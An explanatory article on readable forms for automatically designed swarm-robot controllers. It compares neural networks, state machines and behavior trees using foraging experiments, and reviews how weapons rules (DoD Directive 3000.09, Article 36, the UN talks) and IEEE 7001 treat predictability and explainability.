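# Human-readable representations for automatically designed robot controllers

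## What an automatically designed controller is and the forms it can take

A robot controller is the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into commands for its motors. A robot swarm is a group of robots, usually with identical controllers, that each act on what they sense nearby, without a central commander. Engineers hope to use swarms for mapping, pollution control and disaster recovery, where many cheap machines could keep working after some of them break. Swarms are hard to program because the engineer wants a result from the group, such as a steady flow of objects to a depot, but can only write instructions for the individual robot. Group behavior that arises from interactions and isn't written in any single robot's program is called emergent behavior. There is no general method for finding a program that would produce a desired emergent behavior.

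Automatic design gives this problem to a search algorithm. *Automatic Design of Robot Swarms* (Francesca and Birattari, 2016) describes this as casting a design problem into an optimization problem. The engineer supplies a way of scoring controllers, and an algorithm looks for one that scores well. *Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms* (Birattari, Ligot and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this approach from manual design and from semi-automatic design, in which a human designer stays involved. The search can produce a neural network, which is a large set of numbers, or it can produce a state machine, a behavior tree or a list of rules, which a person can at least try to read.

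### The design loop

An experiment with kilobots, small cheap robots that move using two vibrating motors, illustrates the loop. In *Evolving behaviour trees for swarm robotics*, Jones, Studley and colleagues (2018) put 25 kilobots in a circular nest, with a food region starting 100 mm beyond its edge. Both regions were patterns of projected light. A kilobot picked up a virtual item of food by entering the food region and delivered it by returning to the nest.

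The search kept a population of 25 candidate controllers. For each candidate, a simulator copied the controller onto all 25 robots, ran the swarm for 300 simulated seconds, and did this ten times with the robots facing different ways at the start. Each run produced a score from the objective function, the formula by which the search ranks candidates:

score = k × (items delivered) / (n × v × t / 2d)

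The bracketed term on the right is the maximum number of items that n robots would deliver in time t if they shuttled at speed v across the gap d without wandering. The factor k drops below 1 for controllers that take up too much of the kilobot's small memory. The algorithm copied the three best candidates unchanged into the next generation and filled the other places by tournament, each time drawing three candidates and keeping the best. It then swapped parts between the selected candidates and altered other parts at random. It repeated this cycle for 200 generations. The experimenters ran the search 25 times, which took 1.1 million simulations.

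The best controller averaged 0.075 in simulation and 0.058 on real kilobots. Twenty-five robots moving at about 8 mm a second could deliver at most 300 items, so these scores correspond to roughly 22 and 17 deliveries if the memory penalty did not apply. Researchers call this drop in performance from simulation to physical robots the reality gap. Apart from the penalty for size, the objective function counted only deliveries, so it did not reward a controller for being understandable to people.

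### One foraging robot, written four ways

Our example is a wheeled robot in a walled arena with two black food patches and a white nest. A lamp behind the nest shows the robot which way the nest is. *Automatic modular design of robot swarms using behavior trees as a control architecture* (Ligot et al., 2020) used this layout for 20 robots and runs of 120 seconds. Most of the readable controllers its search produced make a robot wander until it reaches food, then head for the light. The example robot has a light sensor on each side and a "carrying" flag, which becomes 1 when the robot enters a food patch and 0 when it enters the nest. A built-in reflex, outside the controller, turns the robot by a random angle whenever a wall or another robot blocks its way.

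**A neural network.** The simplest kind multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results for each output. Eight weights are enough here:

| Input | Left wheel | Right wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Carrying (0 or 1) | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Light on the left (0 to 1) | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Light on the right (0 to 1) | +0.5 | −0.5 |

A wheel cannot turn faster than 1, so any higher sum counts as 1. Without food, each sum is at least 1.5 whatever the light does, so the robot drives straight at full speed. With food, the sums drop to around 0.5, and a lamp on the left then speeds up the right wheel and slows the left one, turning the robot towards the lamp. None of this is visible at a glance, because the light weights are the same in both cases and only the speed limit hides their effect during the search for food. A reader can work it out from the eight numbers with a few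 minutes of arithmetic, but the network in the experiment of Ligot and colleagues had 24 inputs, two outputs and 50 weights, and many networks have further layers in between. *An overview on automatic design of robot controllers for complex tasks* (Matteini, 2018) treats networks as black boxes "except on very small networks".

**A finite-state machine.** This form consists of named states, each with one behavior, and conditions for moving between them.

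- SEARCH: drive straight at full speed. If the floor is black, go to RETURN.
- RETURN: drive at half speed, turning towards the brighter side. If the floor is white, go to SEARCH.

The machine does not need the carrying flag, because the current state already records whether the robot has food. Published foraging controllers have a similar structure. *A Self-Guided Approach for Navigation in a Minimalistic Foraging Robotic Swarm* (2021) describes one state for robots looking for the target, another for robots looking for the way back, and a third for robots that act as beacons to guide the rest.

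In a probabilistic state machine, a robot whose condition for changing state is met does so only with some probability. *AutoMoDe* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2014) introduced a method that assembles such machines from ready-made behaviors and conditions, and describes the results as "naturally human-readable". One of its conditions is "black floor", which is true with probability β when the ground under the robot is black. If β is 0.1 and the controller runs ten times a second, a robot on black floor changes state after ten checks on average, or one second. The food patches are 30 cm across and the robot covers 12 cm a second, so crossing through the middle takes 2.5 seconds and 25 checks. The chance that the robot leaves the patch still in SEARCH is 0.9 to the power of 25, or about 7 percent. Another condition's probability depends on how many other robots are near, so a crowd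 can gradually shift its members from one behavior to another. A person reading the machine can therefore work out how likely the robot's possible next actions are, but not which one it will take.

**A behavior tree.** Here the actions and conditions are the leaves of a tree, and the inner nodes determine which leaf runs.

```
selector
    sequence
        condition: carrying food?
        action: steer towards the light
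    action: drive straight
```

**A rule set.** This is a list of if-then statements, read from the top until one applies.

1. If carrying, and the light is brighter on the left, turn left.
2. If carrying, and the light is brighter on the right, turn right.
3. If carrying, drive straight at half speed.
4. Otherwise, drive straight at full speed.

The robot's behaviour depends partly on the order of the rules. Moving rule 4 to the top and dropping the word "otherwise" produces a robot that never goes home. Apart from small differences in how sharply it turns aside, the robot behaves the same under all four controllers.

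### How a behavior tree runs

Behavior trees came to robotics from computer games and are now in everyday use. *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning* (2026) describes one software library for them, BehaviorTree.CPP, as the de facto standard in robotics and notes their wide use in Nav2, the navigation software of the ROS2 robot platform. *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Iovino, Scukins and colleagues, 2020) explains how they work. The root sends a signal, called a tick, down the tree at a fixed rate. A node runs only if the tick reaches it, and it immediately returns success, failure or running to its parent. An action returns success when it has achieved its goal, failure when it cannot, and running while it is still under way. A condition returns success if it is true and failure if it is false.

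A sequence node ticks its children from left to right (top to bottom in the listing above) for as long as they succeed. If a child returns failure or running, the sequence stops and returns the same status to its parent. It succeeds only if all its children do. A selector, sometimes called a fallback, goes on to the next child only after a failure. It stops at the first child that returns success or running and returns that status, and it fails only if every child fails.

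When the robot has no food, the root selector ticks the sequence, and the sequence ticks the condition "carrying food?", which fails. The sequence therefore fails without ticking the steering action. The selector then ticks "drive straight", which returns running, and the robot drives. Once the robot has crossed a food patch, the condition succeeds on the next tick. The sequence then ticks the steering action, which returns running, so the selector stops there and doesn't tick "drive straight". The carrying flag supplies the memory that a state machine keeps in its current state. Iovino and colleagues describe this technique, storing the state in a variable outside the tree, as the general way to make a tree work like a state machine.

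Ögren and Sprague (2022), in *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems*, express the same idea mathematically by defining a behavior tree as a pair (u, r). For every situation x that the robot can be in, u gives a motor command and r gives one of the three replies. A sequence of trees 1 and 2 uses the command and reply of tree 2 wherever tree 1 succeeds, and those of tree 1 everywhere else. A selector uses those of tree 2 wherever tree 1 fails, and otherwise those of tree 1. Each combination is also a pair (u, r), so trees can nest to any depth.

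Sequences and selectors also exist in versions with memory, which start the next tick at the child that last returned running. If the root of the foraging tree were a selector with memory, the robot would never deliver anything, because "drive straight" always returns running, so every later tick would go directly to it and the robot would never check the flag again. The difference is easy to miss on paper, where only an asterisk or a letter in the node's name marks it. The kilobot experiment used nodes with memory throughout but avoided this problem because each movement returned success after a single cycle.

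### Three things a reader may want to predict

The easiest thing to predict is the robot's **next action**. Suppose that the foraging robot carries food and its light sensors read 0.8 on the left and 0.2 on the right. The first rule applies, and the robot turns left. With the network, some multiplication gives 0.2 for the left wheel and 0.8 for the right, which also turns the robot left. The forms differ in how much effort this prediction takes, but a patient person will get it right with any of them.

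The **single-robot course** is the path that one robot takes through the arena over a whole run. A robot that has just delivered an item was steering towards the lamp, which stands behind the nest. On white floor it switches to driving straight, so it crosses the nest at full speed, hits the far wall, and bounces off at random until it happens to find the way out. None of the four controllers contains an instruction to hit that wall, so a reader has to combine the rules with the floor plan to predict the collision. One tree in the experiment of Ligot and colleagues included a remedy, a behavior that drives the robot away from the light once it has dropped its item. The course also depends on the robot's body. Early in the kilobot search, the best controller only moved the robots forward, which would seem to take them out of the nest for good. They still collected food, because the uneven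 motors of some kilobots bent their paths into wide arcs that led to the food region and back to the nest.

The **swarm outcome** is what all the robots achieve together, here the number of items that 20 of them deliver in 120 seconds. Loaded robots returning to the nest meet empty ones bouncing around in it, and the reflex sends both off at random angles. This may delay a loaded robot, or it may send an empty one out towards the food sooner than it would have gone alone. Whether a twenty-first robot would increase or reduce deliveries depends on how often and where these meetings happen, which the controller does not specify.

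The answer to one of these questions may not answer another. In simulated foraging, Ligot and colleagues found that the networks, state machines and trees their three design methods produced scored similarly, but the robots moved very differently. Robots controlled by networks drove in circles that happened to pass through a food patch and the nest. The swarm's score was therefore a poor guide to any robot's path. One robot's path can also be a poor guide to how a group behaves. In Jones, Winfield and colleagues (2019), *Onboard Evolution of Understandable Swarm Behaviors*, robots had to push a frisbee in a set direction. A single robot with one of the evolved trees could not do this reliably and pushed the frisbee in a circle or along an erratic path, but two robots with the same tree kept each other on course.

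### The dispute over readable forms

Readable forms are meant to make controllers easier to analyze, repair and verify. Ögren and Sprague note that an observer can find the leaf that is running at any moment and follow its branch up to the root. This gives the reason for the action in plain words if someone has named the nodes well, but evolved trees come without such names. Jones and colleagues argue that a person can in principle analyze any behavior tree piece by piece, like any computer program, whereas the only adequate way to find out what an evolved network will do is to run it. The frisbee experiment is the best evidence here for repair. Jones and colleagues cut the evolved tree from 134 nodes to 9 without changing its behavior, worked out what the remaining nodes did, and then engineered a version that performed about 10 percent better.

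Verification means checking a controller against requirements before it runs. In *CommandSwarm* (2026), a system in which a language model writes behavior trees for swarms, software can parse each tree and reject it if it uses an action outside the permitted set. Ögren and Sprague show how to prove that a robot will stay inside a safe region if its tree gives safety first priority, given equations for how the robot moves. In *A Hierarchical Approach to Evolving Behaviour-Trees for Swarm Control*, Montague, Hart and Paechter (2024) name easy human interpretation as one reason why behavior trees are common in robot swarms.

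Doubters can accept nearly all of this and still object that a readable controller describes one robot, while the engineer wants a result from the swarm. Jones and colleagues, who advocate readable controllers, concede the point. After reading their best kilobot tree clause by clause, they write that understanding a tree does not make it possible to predict the swarm's emergent behavior, which depends on interactions between the robots. They believe, however, that easier reading makes insight into that problem more likely. Their experiment measured how much food the kilobots delivered, and did not test whether anyone who had read the tree could predict that amount.

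## Deciding what a reader must be able to predict

Understanding a controller without being able to predict the swarm is enough for some readers but not for others. An operator who needs to know whether a robot is about to turn doesn't need a forecast of deliveries, but a customer may care only about that forecast. It helps to list the controller's readers and the questions they must answer before choosing its form.

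### Five readers and their questions

Suppose that the foraging robots run the probabilistic state machine, with β as the chance of switching at each check on black floor. A designer who wants to improve the controller might ask how many fewer items 20 robots will deliver if β is halved from 0.1 to 0.05. From the controller, the designer can calculate that the chance of a robot still being in SEARCH after crossing a food patch rises from 7 percent to 28 percent (0.95 to the power of 25). But these robots still hold the food they drove over, and some will wander into the nest by accident. The nest may also be less crowded. To predict the number of items delivered, the designer has to simulate the swarm or model it mathematically.

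The operator watches the robots and can switch them off. They might, for example, see a robot deliver its item and then drive at full speed towards the far wall, and wonder whether it is broken. It isn't, because every robot with this controller drives straight on after a delivery. The operator could learn this from a manual, or from a screen that shows the robot's current state, and might never need to see the controller.

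A safety assessor has to rule out certain behaviors, such as a robot driving faster than half speed while carrying food. This requires checking every next action that the robot could take while loaded. The neural network happens to make this check easy. If L and R are the two light readings, the wheel speeds of a loaded robot are 0.5 + 0.5(R − L) and 0.5 + 0.5(L − R). These always add up to 1, so their average is half speed wherever the lamp is. The rule set is less helpful because "turn left" does not include a speed, so the assessor has to look up the code behind those words. With any of the forms, the assessor must also check the built-in obstacle reflex.

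An accident investigator needs to explain a past event, such as why robot 12 ran into the technician. The controller shows what the robot would do with given sensor readings, but the investigator also needs the readings from that moment. If the controller is a probabilistic state machine, the investigator must also know which state the robot was in, because two robots with the same readings may be in different states if only one of them happened to switch. A log of readings and states would let the investigator replay the decision step by step. Without a log, even a perfectly readable controller only narrows down the possible explanations.

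If the robots are weapons, the representation has one more reader, the legal reviewer, who advises a government on whether it may lawfully use a new weapon. The reviewer might ask what else 20 armed robots could attack while searching an area for enemy vehicles. The answer depends on how the robots interact, who else is in the area, and what the enemy does to confuse the robots.

### The Pentagon's directive

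The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, has requirements for several of these readers. It applies to semi-autonomous weapons and to weapons that can select and engage targets without further help from an operator. It does not apply to unarmed platforms, such as a foraging swarm.

The directive requires designers to use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, notes that this wording was new in the 2023 version and connects it with deep neural networks, which often have problems with transparency. This is the closest the directive comes to requiring a readable controller, but it doesn't define "explainable" or "relevant personnel", and it scales the requirement to the potential consequences of an unintended attack. A contractor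 could try to meet the requirement with a state machine, or with a neural network and a thorough account of how engineers trained and tested it.

The directive requires an interface that a trained operator can easily understand, for example one that shows which actions the system will perform and which the operator must perform. This helps the operator predict the next action, but only by reading it from a display. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained in what the system can do, and must periodically review whether the training helps operators and commanders understand the system's limits in realistic conditions. The directive does not include an exam in which operators must predict what the weapon will do.

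It requires realistic testing of weapons, "including analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", to ensure that they function as anticipated against opponents who adapt. Starting with tests seems right for swarms too. A readable controller may help testers find out why a swarm surprised them, but they have to run the swarm first.

The rules for software changes are more favorable to readable forms. After the first operational tests, testers must look for new "operating states" in changed software. The Pentagon's director of testing can then order extra tests of each new or revised state, and changes to the "state transition matrix" may lead to new tests of the whole system. This matrix describes which states the system can move between. For one foraging robot with the state machine, it is a small table that the designer can copy from the controller:

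| From | To SEARCH | To RETURN |
|---|---|---|
| SEARCH | stays if the floor is not black | moves if the floor is black |
| RETURN | moves if the floor is white | stays if the floor is not white |

A neural network has no such table ready to copy, so its designer would have to decide what counts as a state. The directive doesn't specify whether the matrix should describe a single robot or the whole group. Twenty robots with two states each have about a million (2^20) possible combinations of states, and a table of transitions between them would be too large to be useful to a human reader.

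Before most new autonomous weapons are fielded, three senior officials must also verify that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. A readable controller could save time, but retraining a network might also be fast enough, and the directive doesn't specify a method.

### Legal review and the UN talks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, contains the best-known legal duty to review weapons. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The reviewer must therefore predict what the weapon will do in its expected use. Article 36 does not prescribe a method for making that prediction or mention readable software.

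The United States has not joined the protocol, but its Directive 3000.09 also requires legal reviews. During UN talks in 2026, Ukraine's delegate said that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures, while some members have none (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, machine-made transcript).

Those talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that decide by consensus. A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. Its draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would prohibit the use of such weapons if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. The draft also covers understandable interfaces, investigation of incidents that may have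 broken the law, and legal reviews, which it describes in almost the same words as Article 36.

Under this draft, one way to anticipate a weapon's effects is to restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks it can carry out by itself. None of these restrictions requires anyone to understand the controller. If each of 20 armed robots can attack only once, the swarm can make at most 20 attacks, whatever its program is. This limits the harm that a wrong prediction can lead to, though it doesn't help anyone predict which targets the robots will choose.

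The December draft also calls on states to ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects, with the help of testing and training, but it does not use the words "predictable" or "explainable". The text that delegates discussed at the start of September 2026 contained both words, along with "reliable" and "traceable", and the delegates disagreed about what they meant. Britain's delegate said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" are common technical terms but have no distinct legal meaning. She took "traceable" to mean that someone can reconstruct a system's history, its data and the decision logic behind its outputs, which is close to what an accident investigator needs. Australia wanted "adequately" in front of "predictable" and "explainable", and Britain wanted "sufficiently" in front of "predictable". These qualifiers make the requirement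 easier to accept, but they do not specify how often a prediction may be wrong.

In another United Nations transcript from the same week, Singapore's delegate argued that the legal standard is based on the effects expected beforehand and is "not of perfect prediction". Her example was air defense, where threats arrive within seconds and a person could hardly intervene, so operators have to make their predictions before they switch the system on. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held that the law does not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon, but that users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit its effects. Under this view, the legal test for a swarm mainly concerns the outcome of the whole group, which is the hardest of the three things to predict from a controller.

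On September 3 the chair changed the provision on understanding. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the new wording would only ensure that the system "can be understood". This matters for readable controllers because a state could satisfy the new wording by showing that a suitable person could understand the system, without showing that the officer in charge of it does.

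The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. The chair presented it the following week and again described a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons "can be understood", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same session, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Türkiye had already said, in a United Nations transcript of September 4, that it did not read the report as requiring anyone to share source code. On that reading, an outside expert may never see the controller, even if it is readable.

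In November 2026 the treaty's members gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News, 2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate such a treaty and called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. At the end of 2026 the talks had produced wording about understanding but no new binding rule.

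### IEEE 7001

Outside the military, the engineering association IEEE has a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, IEEE 7001, which dates from 2021. It sets a separate transparency scale for each group of readers: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. Each scale runs from 0 for no transparency to 5 for the most.

On the users' scale, a robot at level 3 can explain on request what it has just done. At level 4 it can also answer questions about what it would do in a given situation. Level 4 doesn't require a readable controller, because the robot's software could feed the imagined sensor readings into a neural network and report the resulting motor commands. The user would then know the next action without having predicted it. The scale for accident investigators deals more with what the robot records.

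IEEE designed the levels so that an assessor can test whether a robot meets them. The standard therefore specifies what a designer must provide more exactly than the military texts do. But it measures the explanations and records people receive, not how well they can predict the robot afterwards.

| Text | Readable controller | Correct prediction | Record of events | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense directive | Explainable technology, in no particular form | The weapon must function as anticipated | Auditable technology, data collection after initial tests | Trials of the weapon |
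| Article 36 | No | Needed for the legal judgment | No | None specified |
| GGE on LAWS draft, December 2025 | Understandable interface only | Effects must be foreseeable enough to limit | Investigation of incidents | Trials and simulations, with no pass mark |
| IEEE 7001 | Depends on the reader and level | The robot answers "what if" questions at level 4 for users | Yes, for investigators | Whether the robot meets a level |

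### Questions for a foraging swarm

None of these texts tests whether a person who reads a controller can predict what the robots will do. A team that wants to know this has to write its own questions, preferably before the search for a controller begins, so that nobody picks questions to suit the result. The easiest questions test simulatability, which is how well a person given the controller and an input can work out what the controller will do, and the team can check the answers by hand. Checking predictions about whole runs takes repeated simulations or trials, because blocked robots turn by random angles. For the same reason, it is fairer to ask the reader for a range than for an exact number.

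The following questions would suit the 20 foraging robots:

- A robot carries food, and its light sensors read 0.3 on the left and 0.6 on the right. Which way does it turn? (**next action**)
- A robot without food has the lamp on its left. Does it turn towards the lamp? (**next action**)
- With β at 0.1, a searching robot is on black floor. How likely is it to switch to RETURN at the next check? (**next action**)
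- A robot has just delivered an item, and no other robot is near. What does it run into first? (**single-robot course**)
- One robot starts in the nest, alone in the arena. How many items does it deliver in 120 seconds? (**single-robot course**)
- How many items do all 20 robots deliver in 120 seconds? (**swarm outcome**)
- If the team doubles the swarm to 40 robots, do deliveries double, rise by less, or fall? (**swarm outcome**)
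- If the team removes one of the two food patches, do deliveries fall by more than half? (**swarm outcome**)

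## Choosing between a neural network, a state machine and a behavior tree

The form of a controller affects how well the robots do their job, how long the search takes and how easily people can read the controller. An experiment can measure these effects by changing the form and keeping the task fixed. Often other things change too, such as the search algorithm or the amount of human knowledge built in, and these can matter more than the form.

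### One robot, two forms

Most research on evolving robot controllers uses neural networks. In *Evolving Behavior Coordination for Mobile Robots using Distributed Finite-State Automata*, Petrovič attributes this to their plasticity and adaptability. In *Towards the light*, Pintér-Bartha, Sobe and Elmenreich (2012) compared a fully connected network with a Mealy machine, a state machine whose output depends on both its current state and its current input. The robot had two light sensors and had to find a lamp that started outside their range. Evolution produced working controllers in both forms. The network was faster and succeeded more often, but the Mealy machine's structure was easier to understand.

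The network had no such advantage in the simulations of Clark, Cissell and Moore (2018), in *Evolving Controllers for a Transformable Wheel Mobile Robot*. Their robot has four wheels with struts that it can push out to climb over obstacles. It had 30 seconds to visit four points in order, and the objective function was:

score = 2n + (1 − d / d_max) + (30 − t) / 30

Here n is the number of points reached, d is the distance to the next point (capped at d_max), and t is the time used, so the highest possible score is 10. The state machine had three states (Forward, Left and Right) and a separate equation for the struts. The network had three inputs, three outputs and no hidden layer, for a total of 12 weights.

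On open ground, the state machine and the network both scored 9.7 and visited all four points in about 10 seconds. The state machine got there in fewer than 10 rounds of evolution and the network in about 120. But the comparison favored the state machine, because Clark and colleagues had drawn its states by hand and started its search from settings that already worked, while the network started from scratch.

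The controllers also behaved differently despite their equal scores. The best network always ran the right wheel at full speed and steered with only the left wheel, so it could only turn left, while the state machine turned both ways. The researchers then evolved new controllers among about 31 boxes and tested the best ones on courses four times as long with twice as many boxes. The state machines reached two points on average, but the networks often reached none. The state machines' advantage may come more from a good human sketch than from the use of state machines.

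Clark and colleagues found that the state machine evolved on open ground had almost mirror-image settings for Left and Right. They could learn only a limited amount about the network's behavior from its weights, because some outputs responded only to particular combinations of inputs. So they plotted the left wheel's speed against each pair of inputs, and saw that the network turned more sharply the further the next point was to one side. They put this gradual steering into a handwritten two-state controller, which finished the open course in 9.9 seconds, a tenth of a second faster than the evolved controllers.

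### State machines that hardly ever change state

A search can also design the states. In the Delft master's thesis *Evolving State Machines as Robot Controllers*, den Toom (2019) evolved state machines in which each state has its own small neural network connecting 24 sensor readings to two wheels. Transitions depend on conditions such as whether one reading is above a threshold. One task was to drive to a lamp and then get as far away from it as possible, which seems to require at least two states.

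The state machines scored about as well as evolved networks, though no controller of either kind really solved the task. Over 1,000 simulations, the machines with three states spent 99.0 percent of their time in a single state, and those with five states spent 99.9 percent. The best machines in early generations used their other states more. Den Toom suggests that these states fell out of use because controllers with one state scored just as well, and that gradual improvement is difficult because adding a transition can change a robot's whole behavior.

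On a second task, reaching a lamp behind obstacles, two of the ten three-state machines did switch states during training. Den Toom compared them with the two best machines that did not. On courses with randomly placed obstacles, the switching pair reached the lamp in 141 of 200 runs and the other pair in 121. Four controllers are too few to settle whether switching helps. He also started the search from a handmade machine that switched between heading for the light and avoiding obstacles, but its evolved descendants again spent about 98 percent of their time in one state.

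A diagram with five circles and arrows between them suggests that the robot divides its task into five parts, when it may do everything in one state. A reader could see this from a log of how long the robot spends in each state, but not from the diagram. That one state contains 48 weights and two constants, as many numbers as the foraging network of Ligot and colleagues. Den Toom's later variant, in which a second small network in each state picks the next state, did produce states that complemented each other, but it also doubled the number of networks the reader has to understand.

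### Building trees and state machines from the same parts

The cleanest comparison for swarms comes from Ligot and colleagues, whose foraging arena is the model for our example. They built a design method called Maple, which produces behavior trees, to be as similar as possible to an existing method called Chocolate, which produces probabilistic state machines. Both control 20 e-pucks, which are small two-wheeled robots, and both assemble controllers from the same twelve handwritten modules. Six modules are behaviors:

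- explore, which means driving straight and turning by a random amount at obstacles
- stop
- move towards the light
- move away from the light
- move towards other robots
- move away from other robots

The other six are conditions. Three detect black, gray or white floor. One becomes more likely to be true as more robots gather nearby, and another becomes less likely. The last is true with a fixed probability, whatever the robot senses.

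Both methods also use the same search algorithm, Iterated F-race. It draws a random set of candidates and tests them all from the same set of starting positions, then from further sets. It drops a candidate whenever a statistical test shows that it is worse than another, and spends the remaining simulation runs on the rest. It then repeats the process with new candidates that resemble the survivors.

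A third method, EvoStick, evolves the 50 weights of a neural network. It doesn't use the modules or Iterated F-race, which the other two methods share. A difference between the trees and the state machines must therefore come from their form, but a difference between either of them and the networks could have other causes.

Maple's trees have a fixed layout with up to four branches, each containing one condition and one action. A simple foraging controller looks like this:

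```
sequence with memory
    selector
        condition: black floor?
        action: explore
    selector
        condition: white floor?
        action: move towards the light
```

On gray floor, the first condition fails, so the selector keeps ticking "explore", which returns running. When the robot reaches black floor, the condition succeeds, so the first selector succeeds and the sequence moves on to the second branch. Because the sequence has memory, it stays there until the robot reaches the white nest, and then starts again from the top. Each condition here determines when the action below it ends, whereas "carrying food?" in the foraging tree shown earlier determined when the action below it could run. The two layouts look very similar, and a reader who mixes them up will get the robot's next action backwards.

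### In simulation and on real robots

Ligot and colleagues first used each method to produce ten controllers, allowing 50,000 simulation runs per controller. They tested every controller once in simulation and once on the physical robots. Besides foraging, they used an aggregation task in which the robots had to gather on one of two black areas. The score was the share of the swarm on the fuller area at the end.

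In foraging, all three methods scored similarly in simulation but did significantly worse on real robots, and the networks' scores fell the most. The network-controlled robots drove in much smaller circles than in simulation and tended to cluster near the lamp. In *Behavior Trees as a Control Architecture in the Automatic Modular Design*, Kuckling, Ligot and colleagues (2018) suspected that friction caused the drop for the trees and state machines, because some real robots got stuck and stopped contributing.

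In the aggregation task, the neural networks had the best scores in simulation and the worst in reality. The real robots running them stayed close to the walls and soon left any black area they found. Robots with trees or state machines searched the arena well and stopped on the black areas, but did not all gather on the same one.

Behavior trees and state machines coped about equally well with the move to real robots. Ligot and colleagues conclude that the ready-made modules protect controllers from losing performance in that move, and that the controller's form is secondary. The evidence that form is secondary is strong, at least for these two tasks. The claim about the modules is plausible but less certain, because the neural networks also came from a different search algorithm. The result therefore does not prove that neural networks in general transfer badly to real robots.

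### When trees win and when state machines win

In a second study, Ligot and colleagues varied the search budget from 500 to 200,000 simulation runs. They produced 20 controllers with each method at each budget and tested them in simulation. At 120 seconds a run, the largest budget is about 278 days of simulated robot time per controller.

In foraging, neither behavior trees nor state machines beat random wandering with 500 or 1,000 runs. With 5,000 runs, only the trees did. The state machines needed 200,000 runs to outperform the trees found with 5,000. In aggregation, the trees needed 1,000 runs to beat a simple handmade strategy of wandering and stopping on black floor, and the state machines needed 10,000. The trees were better at 1,000 and 5,000 runs, and the two performed similarly above that. Even at the best median score, only 13 of the 20 robots were on the same area.

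The search finds trees faster because there are fewer possible trees than state machines. Ignoring the adjustable numbers inside the modules, a tree with four branches, each with six possible conditions and six possible actions, has 36^4, or about 1.7 million, variants. A state machine in this experiment can have four states with four outgoing transitions each. Choosing one of six conditions for each of the 16 transitions gives 6^16, or about 2.8 trillion, combinations, without counting the choice of behaviors.

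With 200,000 runs, however, state machines were significantly better at foraging. Their robots searched only the gray part of the arena, where the food patches are, and left the nest at once if they wandered into it. Three of the ten state machines in the first study had already done this. A machine for this strategy could look like this:

- EXPLORE: wander. If the floor is black, go to RETURN. If the floor is white, go to LEAVE.
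- RETURN: move towards the light. If the floor is white, go to LEAVE.
- LEAVE: move away from the light. If the floor is gray, go to EXPLORE.

EXPLORE needs two exits, one for finding food and one for entering the nest by accident. A state in Chocolate can have up to four exits, but an action in Maple has only one. Adding a third branch to the tree above would make a robot leave the nest after delivering food. A robot that strayed into the nest without food would still wander there, because only black floor ends its exploration.

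### Why the power of behavior trees did not help

Ligot and colleagues cite proofs by Ögren and coworkers that, in theory, behavior trees can reproduce any finite-state machine using only sequences and selectors. The usual method is to store the state in a variable, as with the carrying flag, but none of the twelve modules can write to one, and Maple's layout has no room for such a tree. The proofs also don't establish that a search will find the equivalent tree, or that it would be easier to read than the state machine.

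Maple's layout is so restrictive because its behaviors never report success or failure. They come from a method for state machines, where a behavior runs until some outside condition ends it. A simple robot can't tell when it has finished exploring, so "explore" always returns running, and an ordinary sequence would never move on to the next step.

A reviewer in PeerJ's *Review History* questioned whether the restriction was necessary and proposed treating the motors as a resource that only one action can use at a time. The first action to use them would return success, and any later one would return running. This would allow more varied trees, though an action would then return success for gaining control of the motors, even if it had achieved nothing.

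Ligot and colleagues tried five other layouts, with 50,000 simulation runs for each controller. In one, every action returned success at random, with a probability that the search could adjust. Most of the resulting controllers did little but explore, and they foraged worse than Maple's. In another, an action could come before a condition in a branch, which created dead ends where the robot repeated one action for the rest of the run. None of the five layouts beat Maple at foraging, and only one beat it at aggregation.

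Kuckling, van Pelt and Birattari (2022), in *AutoMoDe-Cedrata*, instead designed new modules for trees. Trying to join other robots returns success when the robot has more neighbors than one threshold, and failure when it has fewer than another. A robot can also send one of six signals, whose meaning is determined by the search, and wait for a reply. If none arrives in time, the action returns failure. Exploring and stopping still always return "running". The trees can have three levels, with up to four actions and four conditions.

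Human designers reliably built good controllers from these parts for two missions, so the form was expressive enough. Kuckling and colleagues tried Iterated F-race, genetic programming (which recombines and mutates parts of trees) and grammatical evolution (which uses a grammar to translate strings of numbers into trees). These automatic methods did not discover the communication strategies that the human designers used. The search was the bottleneck here, and a more expressive form would not have removed it.

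### Two surprises for readers

The layout that beat Maple at aggregation swaps the two kinds of inner node, so that an action runs only while its condition holds. Most of the trees with this layout contain no "stop" action, yet their robots stop on the black areas. They do so because a robot stands still whenever no action is running. In an arena with gray floor around the black areas, the following tree would be enough:

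```
selector with memory
    sequence
        condition: gray floor?
        action: explore
```

The condition fails on black floor, the selector has no other branch to run, and the robot stays where it is. Most trees in three of the other layouts also relied on this effect. These trees contain no explicit instruction that makes the robots gather, so they need a note explaining what the motors do when no action runs.

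Names can be similarly misleading. For example, Kuckling and colleagues' "Emit Signal" module also sets the speed of both wheels to zero, which its name doesn't suggest.

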